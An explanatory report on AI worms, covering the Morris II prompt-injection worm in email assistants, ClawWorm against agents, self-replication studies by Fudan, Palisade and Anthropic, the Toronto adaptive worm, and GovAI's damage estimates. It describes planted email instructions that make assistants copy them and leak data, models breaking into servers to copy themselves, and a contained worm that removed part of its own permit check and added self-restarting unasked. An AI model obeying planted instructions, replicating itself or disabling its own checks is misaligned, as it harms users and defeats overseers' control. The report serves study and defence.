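Morris II attacks AI assistants that draft emails. Before writing a draft, the assistant searches the user's stored emails for relevant ones and gives them to a language model as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives those emails and the user's request as one stretch of text, so it may treat a sentence in an old email as an instruction. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

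*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that instructions planted in an email can copy themselves from one AI assistant to another. The attacker sends one email, and the recipient's assistant stores it. When the assistant later retrieves that email to help write a new one, the instructions get the model to copy them into the draft and do something harmful, such as adding private details from other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the next recipient's assistant stores the instructions too, and the process repeats.

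Morris II installs no program on anyone's computer. The attacker can't control where it spreads, because users decide whom they write to. The private details go to those recipients, not to the attacker, so the main harm is embarrassment.

Cohen and colleagues call Morris II "zero-click" because the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically. In the cases Cohen and colleagues describe, a person also has to send the infected draft, and the planted text is visible in that draft unless the attacker has hidden it. Morris II therefore depends on people more than WannaCry or the Toronto worm does.

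### What the Morris II experiments measured

The researchers built their own email assistant around a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of attacking a real email service. They gave it 2,000 emails sent or received by 20 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

In 3,000 tests, the researchers placed the worm among an employee's stored emails and asked the assistant for a draft. A test succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the worm, copied it word for word and leaked at least one private detail. When the assistant used 20 stored emails as background, about a fifth of its replies and expanded drafts met all three conditions and would have passed on the worm. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new message from a subject line alone, because it retrieved the worm less often.

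The leaked details were unreliable. In a separate test, the model made up between 26% and 37% of the email addresses in its output, often basing them on people's names.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated chains of 20 infections, with each employee's assistant passing the worm to the next. The model copied the worm and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step. By the 20th, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. The researchers always put the worm among the retrieved emails in this test, so the figures measure how well the worm keeps working after repeated copying, but not how often it would reach a 20th person.

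The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renames the worm RAGworm and reports that it spreads faster, with each infected assistant infecting 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, 20 infections would take about 100 emails. A busy office worker might send that many in three days, but many would go to the same few colleagues, whose assistants would already be infected.

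### The defence its authors proposed

A worm of this kind has to reproduce its own text, so the same passage appears in both the stored email and the new draft. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares the two and warns the user if they are suspiciously similar. They called it the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary drafts.

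Even at that low rate, if one draft in 10,000 carried a worm, users would see about 150 false alarms for every real one and might learn to ignore the alarms.

The detector was also less reliable on unfamiliar emails. The researchers tried it on messages from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. Given one infected and one ordinary draft, it would rate the infected one as more suspicious 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the detector. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers did not test it against messages designed to evade it, and they say such messages might succeed.

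The Morris II researchers also considered simpler measures, such as storing emails only from known senders. This would block a stranger's first message but would help less once the worm was spreading, because infected emails would then come from colleagues and friends.

### The 1988 worm behind the name

Morris II takes its name from a worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released from a computer at MIT in November 1988. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris said he had wanted to measure the size of the network, but his program repeatedly copied itself onto the same machines until they became too slow to use.

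Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* identifies a closer link between Morris II and the 1988 Morris worm than their name, a shared problem it describes as "data overlapping with control". The 1988 worm sometimes spread by sending a program more data than it had room for, so that the computer ran some of the data as instructions. Morris II does something similar with language, since the assistant's model treats an email's contents as a command.

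Gary McGraw, discussing the Toronto worm with Fortune (2026), described AI as the "brain" that lets a worm look for any bug instead of a single one. The 1988 Morris worm had more than one way in, including guessing passwords, but Robert Morris had chosen all of them before he released it.

### AI as victim and AI as attacker

Morris II targets AI applications. The attacker devises the attack in advance, and the assistant's model carries it out because it can't distinguish the planted text from a legitimate request. In the Toronto worm, the AI itself acts as the attacker, and its victims need not use AI. Guan and colleagues draw the same distinction, describing the model in earlier prompt-based worms as mainly "the propagation environment or target".

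| | Morris II | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|
| What it attacks | AI email assistants | Servers, workstations and connected devices with a usable weakness |
| What carries the copy | Text inside an email | Software that the worm installs on the host |
| What does the reasoning | The attacker, beforehand; the victim's model only follows the text | The worm's own language model, during the attack |
| Who pays for the computing | Whoever pays for the victim's email assistant | The owners of captured GPU machines, by design; the researchers, in the main tests |
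| What stops it | Changes to the assistant, or a filter on what it reads and writes | Fewer weak hosts, segmentation, and finding the infected machines, especially those with GPUs |

Morris II also costs its attacker nothing for each new infection and runs on AI computing that somebody else pays for. However, an email assistant infected with Morris II uses that computing to produce another copy of the same text, while the Toronto worm uses it to plan a new attack.

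The defences differ as well. Against Morris II, the company behind an email assistant could change the product once and protect every customer, and the supplier of the model could watch for the worm's text. Neither has any control over the Toronto worm, which brings its own model. Patching every server would not protect a company from Morris II, which does not need a flaw in the server's software.

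### ClawWorm and the spread to AI agents

Newer AI agents can run commands, open files and send messages on their owners' behalf, so a text-based worm could do more damage through them than through an email assistant, which can do little except write. In *AgentWorm* (March 2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested such a worm on OpenClaw, a freely available agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. They originally called the worm ClawWorm, the name used in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), a study of similar attacks.

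The worm begins with a single message that gets an agent to adopt harmful instructions. The agent keeps them after a restart and passes them on to other agents it communicates with. Zhang and colleagues combined three ways of delivering the instructions, three kinds of harm and five language models, and ran 2,250 trials, an average of 50 per combination. The attack succeeded in 63% of them. Delivery through add-ons from OpenClaw's public marketplace worked best, succeeding in 82% of trials. The longest chains reached five further agents, and most failures to spread occurred because models garbled the text when passing it on.

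Zhang and colleagues present ClawWorm as the first self-copying worm against a widely used agent system. They also say earlier worms of this kind managed only a single step, which is unfair to Morris II, because Cohen and colleagues tested it over 20 simulated steps. ClawWorm's advance was in its target. Morris II ran on an assistant that Cohen and colleagues had built for the purpose, whereas ClawWorm ran on an unmodified copy of widely used software, although on a private test network. An adapted version also worked on a second agent program, Hermes Agent, at a similar rate.

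OpenClaw has a sandbox setting that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, and it stopped the worm completely. The researchers examined publicly available configurations and found that owners hardly ever used the effective controls. They write in their summary that none did, and later that almost none did.

ClawWorm falls between Morris II and the Toronto worm. An infected agent uses its own model to attack the next agent, and it can run commands on a real computer. But ClawWorm can spread only among machines that run a suitable agent, and it gets in by persuading that agent instead of breaking in.

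*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), by Ben Nassi of the Morris II team, Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt, calls attacks of this type "promptware", meaning prompt injections that work like malware. Their survey counts the stages each attack completes, from entry to the final harm. AI worms completed more stages than any other category, with two of the three completing five, though three cases are too few to say much about worms in general. One of the three, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

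In the 2024 version of their paper, quoted by MediaPost, the Morris II team predicted that such worms would appear "in the next few years in real products". Two years later, ClawWorm showed that a real product was vulnerable, though only in a laboratory test.

### The Fudan tests: copying without breaking in

Other researchers have tested whether an AI system can copy itself, including its model, onto another computer. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first of two such studies, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The researchers told two AI systems to replicate themselves and then left them alone. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in nine.

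With only ten trials, a system that succeeds five times could have a true success rate of about 19% to 81%, so the gap between the two models could be chance.

The second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed in March 2025 and was much broader. Of 32 AI systems, 11 managed to copy themselves, including some whose models had only 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Generally more capable models succeeded more often. The study shows that small open-weight models could handle the installation step more than a year before the Toronto worm.

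But the Fudan systems already had access to the place where the copy would go, as Air and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work. The tests therefore covered the last stage of a worm's cycle, but not finding a target or breaking into it.

The Fudan team also reported that some systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, which raises a different fear, that an AI might spread on its own initiative. The evidence is mixed, and whether a model tries to copy itself seems to depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when the researchers put them under operational pressure. They also cite AISI, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though models' success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

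In 2024 the Fudan team called self-replication a "red line" partly because leading AI companies listed it among the gravest risks in their safety policies. Since then, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy has dropped it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

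### The Palisade study: breaking in and copying the whole model

In Palisade Research's experiment, published on 7 May 2026, AI models had to break into a server before they could copy themselves onto it. Air and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show an AI doing both.

For most of their models, copying was a bigger obstacle than breaking in. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

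| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Started a working copy | Copies per server controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) | 16% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) | 83% |

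Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy itself because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Its result shows how well a stronger attacker could spread a weaker model. Claude improved quickly at this task, as Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in only 6% of its runs.

The Toronto worm had the opposite difficulty. Even after identifying a host's weakness, it gained control in only 44% of its attempts, but once it had control, it started a copy 88% of the time. The targets partly explain the difference, because each Palisade server had one simple weakness. The copies also differed, since most Toronto copies contained only the agent, which the team had written programs to install. When the worm also had to install a model, its success rate fell to 69%, not far above the 57% of Palisade's best open-weight model.

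Copying a model is hard partly because of its size. The largest Qwen model in the study takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take at least 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second network, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in total. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside expert Watkins, who objected that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". He considered it unfeasible for a model as large as Claude Mythos and was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks. His objection is weaker against the Toronto design, which puts a single-GPU model on a few hosts and a much smaller agent on the rest.

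Palisade also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. With the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, a copy would need an average of about five, 11 and 16 attempts, respectively, to produce one new copy. Each Palisade copy had only one target, so most chains would soon have ended. The Toronto worm could keep spreading despite a modest success rate because its copies had many targets and could try again.

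Palisade published a simulator that estimates how far such agents would spread if they were equally effective in the real world, according to The Decoder. That is a large assumption. Air and colleagues themselves write that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Their experiments did not test this step, because the researchers told each model which server to attack.

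### How much of the Toronto worm was new

Each of the worm's main abilities had appeared somewhere before June 2026. AI agents could already adapt their attacks to a network of several machines. Guan and colleagues cite Incalmo, which succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments, and ARTEMIS, which outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a large organisation's live network. Both used large closed models, and neither copied itself.

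| Work | How it reached the next system | What it copied | Where the model ran | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, 2024 | An assistant repeated planted text | Text | On the email assistant's usual AI service | 20 simulated steps |
| Fudan University, 2024–2025 | The researchers gave it access | The whole AI system | On the test computers | One step |
| ClawWorm, March 2026 | An agent accepted planted instructions | Text or an add-on | Wherever each agent's model already ran | 5 steps |
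| Palisade, May 2026 | It broke into a server the researchers had named | The model and its harness | On the server it had broken into | 3 steps |
| Toronto, June 2026 | It found hosts and broke into them | The agent; also the model, in a separate test | On a shared pool in the main runs | 7 generations |

Guan and colleagues write that the combination of generated reasoning, self-replication and self-sustaining computing power "has not been empirically demonstrated until now". Palisade's chain of four servers is a strong counterexample. At each step, a model worked out how to exploit a different weakness, installed itself on the server's own GPU and attacked the next server from there. Guan and colleagues do not mention that study when they discuss earlier replication research, perhaps because it came out so shortly before theirs.

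Palisade went further in one respect by running the full cycle without a break, whereas the Toronto team tested the capture of computing power separately.

A narrower version of the Toronto claim holds up. No earlier system did all three of the things the Toronto worm did, which were to find its own targets on an unfamiliar network, break into many kinds of machine and keep multiplying. Palisade's servers all ran the same operating system and needed a large GPU, and each copy attacked one server that the researchers had chosen. The Toronto worm began with no map of the network and spread even to devices far too weak to run a language model. Its copies shared passwords and retried hosts on which others had failed.

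Cheek (2026) wrote in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, a July opinion article for TechRadar, "The AI worm isn't a breakthrough. It's a confirmation." This view is more modest than the headline suggests, and it fairly describes the worm's parts, which other researchers had already shown to work. Jamieson O'Reilly similarly saw the worm as a warning sign but not a surprise.

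Combining the parts matters because success at each step did not guarantee that a small model could sustain an outbreak. An error at one stage can end the whole attack, as happened in most of Palisade's runs. Before June, researchers could reasonably have expected a worm to die out if most of its attempts failed. The Toronto tests showed that such a worm keeps spreading on an undefended network full of weak machines.

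## How much damage AI worms could do

The Toronto tests counted infected machines, but the damage from a worm also depends on what it does to those machines and who relies on them. In a post that Scientific American quoted in June, Guan and colleagues wrote that "the risk is enormous", because water, energy, finance and health care all depend on networked computers. That explains why a large attack would be harmful, but not how likely one is or how much damage it would do.

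In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in detail how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. Their estimates are for a different kind of worm from the Toronto prototype. They depend on a rare and powerful kind of attack, whereas the prototype exploited ordinary weaknesses.

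### What past worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. NotPetya, a worm that Russia released against Ukraine in June 2017, entered companies through an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, then spread inside each company's network. It reached other countries because companies such as the shipping firm Maersk had linked their Ukrainian computers to networks elsewhere.

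According to the study, WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines and NotPetya about 670,000. The damage works out to roughly $4,300 per machine for WannaCry and $15,000 for NotPetya. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could decrypt the files, and it also corrupted the records a computer needs to start up and find its data. A worm's cost therefore depends on both how far it spreads and its payload, the part that does the harm.

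WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. After seven hours, a kill switch stopped WannaCry from encrypting new machines, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, though this is a judgement about hypothetical attacks.

Larger figures for older worms are unreliable. One dataset, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, lists $65 billion for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, and $67 billion for MyDoom, from 2004, but Johansmeyer himself doubts these numbers. Their sources give no method, so nobody can check them, and some came from consultancies with a reason to exaggerate.

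The dataset is more useful as a count of attacks. Of its 17 major worms, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004, and only WannaCry and NotPetya have appeared since 2009. Individual hackers wrote many of the early ones. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks. Email filters and automatic updates then made such worms much harder to write. Halstead and Righetti want to know whether AI could let individuals write them again.

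### The GovAI risk model

In their view, most people who would release a destructive worm today lack an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one works over a network without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code, gives administrator rights or higher, and is effective against more than ten million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya both used elite exploits.

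The study imagines that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. It also assumes that the AI is an open-weight model without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and use the same calculation for each:

chance of an attack by one group in a year (p) = chance that it is able × chance that at least one member is willing

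They then combine the groups:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage from an attack

Suppose one group has a 10% chance of attacking in a given year, another has a 20% chance and the rest have none. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.8 billion a year. This is an average over many possible years, most of which have no attack.

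The table gives the estimated chance that at least one member of each group would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. These estimates show why individuals matter so much in this model.

| Group | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced teams, such as criminal gangs | 4% | 60% | 90% |
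| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 3% | 35% | 5% |

There may be a million hobbyists, so at least one of them is almost certain to be willing to release a worm. Organised groups have more to lose. Conficker infected about ten million machines in 2008, but the gang behind it never used it for a major attack because the worm had drawn too much attention. North Korea, which was apparently behind WannaCry, received only about $250,000 in ransom payments from it. The country has made far more from targeted thefts, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

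By the authors' figures, a ten-point rise in the ability of lone professionals adds 8.5 percentage points to the chance of an attack by that group, while the same rise for states like North Korea adds 0.4 points. The respondents disagreed most about the organised groups, so anyone who accepts the median expert's estimate of 57% has reason to worry much more about such states.

The model treats everyone in a group as equally capable, which doesn't fit the scenario well. The survey's estimate was 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals, and a quarter of that is 2,500 to 25,000. With that many capable hackers, the chance that at least one is willing could be far higher than 25%. Halstead and Righetti say in a note that they should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately. The model also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who could use the same AI to find and fix flaws, and this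 omission makes the risk look larger.

### What the survey found

GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first round, in July and August 2025, had eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, again had 13 forecasters but only four experts.

Halstead and Righetti conclude from the risk model that the imagined AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed such AI was widely available. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

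The direct estimates are higher partly because they cover every attack in the year, while the model covers only the first. A first attack could inspire imitators or push companies to improve their security, and the authors did not try to predict which would happen.

Halstead and Righetti describe all the results as order-of-magnitude guides. The second round had only four experts, so one person's answer could shift the median considerably. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts. Respondents also could not discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's reasons.

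The survey also covered two ways to reduce the risk. One was to keep the model behind a company's safeguards, and the other was to give trusted defenders four months with it before its weights became public. The median respondent in each group thought either measure would help, but individuals disagreed widely about how much.

Both rounds took place before Claude Mythos, when the best models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. The median forecaster expected the imagined level of AI in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, dates that Halstead and Righetti say "now appear conservative". They do not think AI has reached that level, because Anthropic had released no version of Mythos to the public without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

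AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Mythos appeared in April, so if that estimate holds, an equivalent open-weight model would be due between August and November 2026.

### One powerful exploit or many ordinary weaknesses

The evidence that elite exploits are the main obstacle comes largely from 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry struck four weeks later and NotPetya at the end of June, both using the leaked exploits. NSA staff had reportedly spent nearly a year finding the main flaw and writing code to exploit it. By contrast, criminals can now buy a payload like WannaCry's or NotPetya's for about $1,000.

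But the leak also shows that an exploit is not enough to make a destructive worm. Anyone could download the tools, yet states built the two most destructive worms, and one of those, WannaCry, was still full of mistakes. Halstead and Righetti accept that building the rest of a worm takes real skill. If AI could write exploits but not help with the rest, many lone hackers would still fail. The Toronto harness does much of that work, although it took specialists to build.

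Guan and colleagues argue that an attacker does not need an elite exploit, because most networks contain plenty of known flaws, weak passwords and bad settings. Their worm often failed to exploit the WannaCry flaw, the target of the most famous elite exploit, but it still spread through most of the network by other routes.

The two positions lead to different expectations about an outbreak:

| | Worm with one elite exploit | Adaptive worm using ordinary weaknesses |
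|---|---|---|
| Size | Millions of machines could be open to it at once | Depends on how many weak machines each copy can reach |
| Speed | Hours | Days or weeks, at the speed of the Toronto prototype |
| Likely victims | Anyone running the unpatched software, including large companies | Owners of neglected machines, including small firms and households |

Both can be right, because ordinary weaknesses were enough for a worm to spread through FakeCorp, while the GovAI study concerns attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Damage on that scale requires either a very large number of infections or especially costly ones.

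To cause $1 billion in damage, a worm would have to infect roughly 67,000 machines at NotPetya's average cost per machine, or 230,000 at WannaCry's. The Toronto worm made about 20 copies in a week, so it would have to make that many on each of some 3,300 to 11,000 networks like FakeCorp. If it made only four copies on each, as it might where one host in five is vulnerable, it would have to spread through about 17,000 to 58,000 networks.

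The Toronto tests took place on a single network, so they don't show how easily the worm would move from one company to another. Firewalls usually block most connections from outside, and an elite exploit matters partly because it can get in through programs that must accept them. The cost per machine could also differ greatly from the 2017 averages, because a forgotten camera is worth little and a hospital server may be worth far more than $15,000 to the people who depend on it.

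Halstead and Righetti write that a worm might do comparable harm without an elite exploit, either by combining many weaker exploits or by changing its own code to get around defences. They add that such worms might become possible sooner. But they left both kinds out of their estimates, which cover only worms that cannot change their own code after release. The Toronto worm wrote new attacks as it spread and sometimes altered its own program, so GovAI's dollar figures do not apply to it.

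An attacker can combine the two approaches, as NotPetya's makers did. They used the accounting program to enter thousands of companies and the leaked exploits to attack unpatched machines. The worm also took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to patched machines. An adaptive worm with an elite exploit could do the same with a much wider range of weaknesses. It could enter many networks quickly through one weakness, then spend days looking for others inside each network.

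Halstead and Righetti's estimates don't cover the worst fears about water and energy systems, because they exclude physical damage, which the two consider very hard to cause through a cyberattack. Stuxnet, the US-Israeli worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was part of an operation that cost $1–2 billion, according to the CIA's director at the time. That sum included spies and full-scale tests on copies of the centrifuges. A worm could still disrupt a water company by locking its office computers, but that would do less harm than taking control of its pumps.

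### Anthropic's warning about household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which warns that small models may be "months away" from being able to copy themselves onto smart ovens, cheap TV boxes and similar devices. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to grow slowly, doubling in size every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

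Their warning rests on several separate tests. In the best known, which Papernot singled out as new, 15 cheap TV boxes shared a model too large for any one of them. However, people, not an AI, divided the model and installed the pieces, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

Another experiment tested whether a model could set up a second model on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of device. Ordinary malware does badly at this task because each type of device needs different software and produces different errors.

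The test on eight simulated Android devices came closest to a worm. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic placed a worm on one of the devices. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to manage every step. It completed all but one of its trials, and in that one it reached seven of the eight devices.

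However, GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model with eight billion parameters, not copying itself, according to 量子位. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box, so a real worm of this design would still depend on powerful hardware somewhere. The models small enough for cheap devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. No test included a small model that spread from device to device by itself.

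Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Nolan reports that when small models left advice for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. The Toronto worm's copies also shared what they had found.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the warning. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. He said it still hadn't shown what the headline claimed.

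His point about instructions matters if the fear is that an AI will spread on its own initiative, but much less for crime, since a criminal would give the same instructions. The missing login is a better objection, because the Toronto worm failed most often at breaking in. Anthropic itself said it had simplified the tests and removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

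Household devices are often poorly protected. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked machines under an attacker's control) contained more than two million devices, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. Attackers therefore do not need an AI to capture such devices in large numbers. An AI would let a worm work out how to use a type of device that the worm's author had not prepared for.

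Such a network would have modest computing power. Anthropic's researchers estimated that two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second, according to 量子位. That is about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. If each copy ran at the 0.39 tokens a second that the TV boxes achieved in the test, the total would be 52,000.

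Speed is a more serious limit on growth. If each attack took 300 model responses of 500 tokens, a group of 15 TV boxes would take about four and a half days to attack one more device. Even if every attack succeeded, the network would take about seven weeks to double in size. To double every few days, as Zhou and Freeman suggest, a worm would need faster devices, a smaller model or an attack that required far less text.

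If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, a single infection could grow to two million in about nine weeks. That would give defenders far more time than WannaCry did, but many owners of smart devices never install updates and would not notice an infection.

The direct damage from infecting a TV box might be small, since the box holds little of value. Papernot told Vennavally-Rao that attackers could use household devices to reach more sensitive ones or to add computing power for attacks on hospitals and other essential services. A large botnet can also flood a website or network with traffic until it fails. Halstead and Righetti accept that this could be costly, depending on the victim, but expect it to do less harm than a worm that destroys data.

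### AI in real attacks

Attackers have already used AI to break into organisations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They "succeeded in a small number of cases", according to Anthropic's account, which Schneier quotes in *AI as Cyberattacker*.

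The campaign had a low success rate, as the Toronto tests did. But its operators made the main decisions, and Anthropic could see the activity and stop it.

Some malware has also used a language model while running. In November 2025 Google described several examples, including a program that a Russian state-linked group had used against Ukraine. That program got its commands from an online model, so it too depended on a service that someone else could switch off.

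The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were models under evaluation, not a criminal's worm. None of these attacks combined a separate plan for each machine with copies that continued the attack from captured machines.

An adaptive worm with its own model would be harder to recognise than the espionage campaign. No AI company would have a record of its requests, and a victim who found only a stolen password or an old flaw might mistake the attack for an ordinary break-in. To identify the worm, investigators would need to find the model or the traffic between it and the other infected machines. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had released such a worm.

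## What was published and what was withheld

Papernot's team published evidence that their worm works but kept the worm itself private. Such research can help attackers as well as defenders, a problem the team discusses before the paper's introduction. They wanted to make the threat credible enough for other scientists to examine, without revealing details that would make such a worm much easier to build.

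### What the public can read

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Open-weight, released in 2025, unmodified, runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory | Its name |
| Harness | The eight stages of an attack and an outline of five roles the model plays | The other roles, most of the tools and the configuration |
| Code | None | All of it |
| Test network | Each host's operating system and planted weaknesses | The files needed to rebuild the network |
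| Results | Averages, attempts and successes for each host, reasons for failure | The underlying data |
| Containment | The four layers of protection and their known gaps | Some details of the laboratory's servers |

The paper and its web page also give defensive advice, including segmentation, faster patching and signs of the prototype that monitoring software could look for. Guan and colleagues mention several engineering problems they solved in the harness but don't explain how.

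Withholding the model's name probably gives little protection, because a limited number of models fit the published description and an attacker would do better with a newer one anyway. The harness is more important to keep secret, because building it took specialist knowledge. But the paper explains in general terms why small models fail at long attacks and what kind of help they need, which would help a skilled builder get started.

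### Two promises to share more

Guan and colleagues promise to release the test environment as open-source software "upon publication". The preprint was already public, so they presumably mean formal publication after peer review, which was under way in June. They are also working with the University of Toronto on a way to give vetted researchers access to the worm's code for defensive work, under usage agreements.

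Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026. Guan and colleagues still say on the project's web page that they are working to establish the vetting process. They have not said publicly who would do the vetting, whether researchers abroad could apply or whether the code could leave Toronto.

The test environment would be useful even without the worm. Other researchers could run an ordinary attack program without AI on the same 33 hosts and count how many it took over. The Toronto team did not report such a comparison, so nobody knows how much of the spread depended on the language model. Researchers could also add well-maintained machines or security software to the network and test their own AI agents there.

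With access to the code, a security company could check whether its product detects the worm, and independent researchers could repeat the 15 runs. But each person given a copy could leak it or have it stolen. The university could reduce that risk by keeping the worm in Toronto and letting outsiders send in defences for the team to test.

### How the team contained the worm

Since the worm could disable any protection inside a virtual machine, the team put the essential controls in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and in the laboratory's supporting servers. They used four layers:

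- A filter on each server blocked network traffic from the virtual machines unless a rule specifically allowed it.
- A substitute for the internet supplied stored copies of ordinary software that the worm needed to install itself, and returned errors for anything else.
- Further rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from sending traffic to the internet.
- Each copy of the worm had to obtain a permit before it could start. The permit service refused requests from outside the test network, and it refused all requests if any containment rule had changed.

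The permit was meant to prevent accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop. It would not stop a thief, who could remove the check from the code. In early experiments, a fault in the check stopped new copies of the worm from starting on two operating systems. On several occasions, the copy that had tried to launch them found and removed part of the check, without being told to, and tried again successfully. The outer controls kept working, and Guan and colleagues report that the worm never got out of the laboratory.

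The team had deliberately left out automatic restarting, but in two runs the worm set up a copy of itself to restart if someone stopped it, and the researchers had to undo this. A team that leaves a dangerous ability out of a prototype can't assume that the model won't add it.

The containment had weak points. After the experiments, the team found that a copy of the worm with administrator rights could have sent messages to a few supporting services in the laboratory, but could not have received replies. They rated the gap as low severity and described a fix. In the separate GPU tests, some virtual machines had direct access to real GPUs, which weakens the barrier between a virtual machine and the server running it. Cloud companies avoid this arrangement for customers they do not trust.

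The worm would have needed a zero-day vulnerability in the hypervisor or its supporting systems to escape, and the prototype exploited only known weaknesses. Relying on that limit was reasonable for a small model published in 2025, but would be a poor safeguard with a model that can find new flaws. Guan and colleagues say future experiments will need more layers of protection.

The most visible failure was a human error involving the file of administrator passwords, which spoiled one run. Those passwords opened only machines inside FakeCorp, so the mistake endangered no one outside it. A similar mistake with a password for the laboratory's own servers could have been much more serious.

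### Advice before publication

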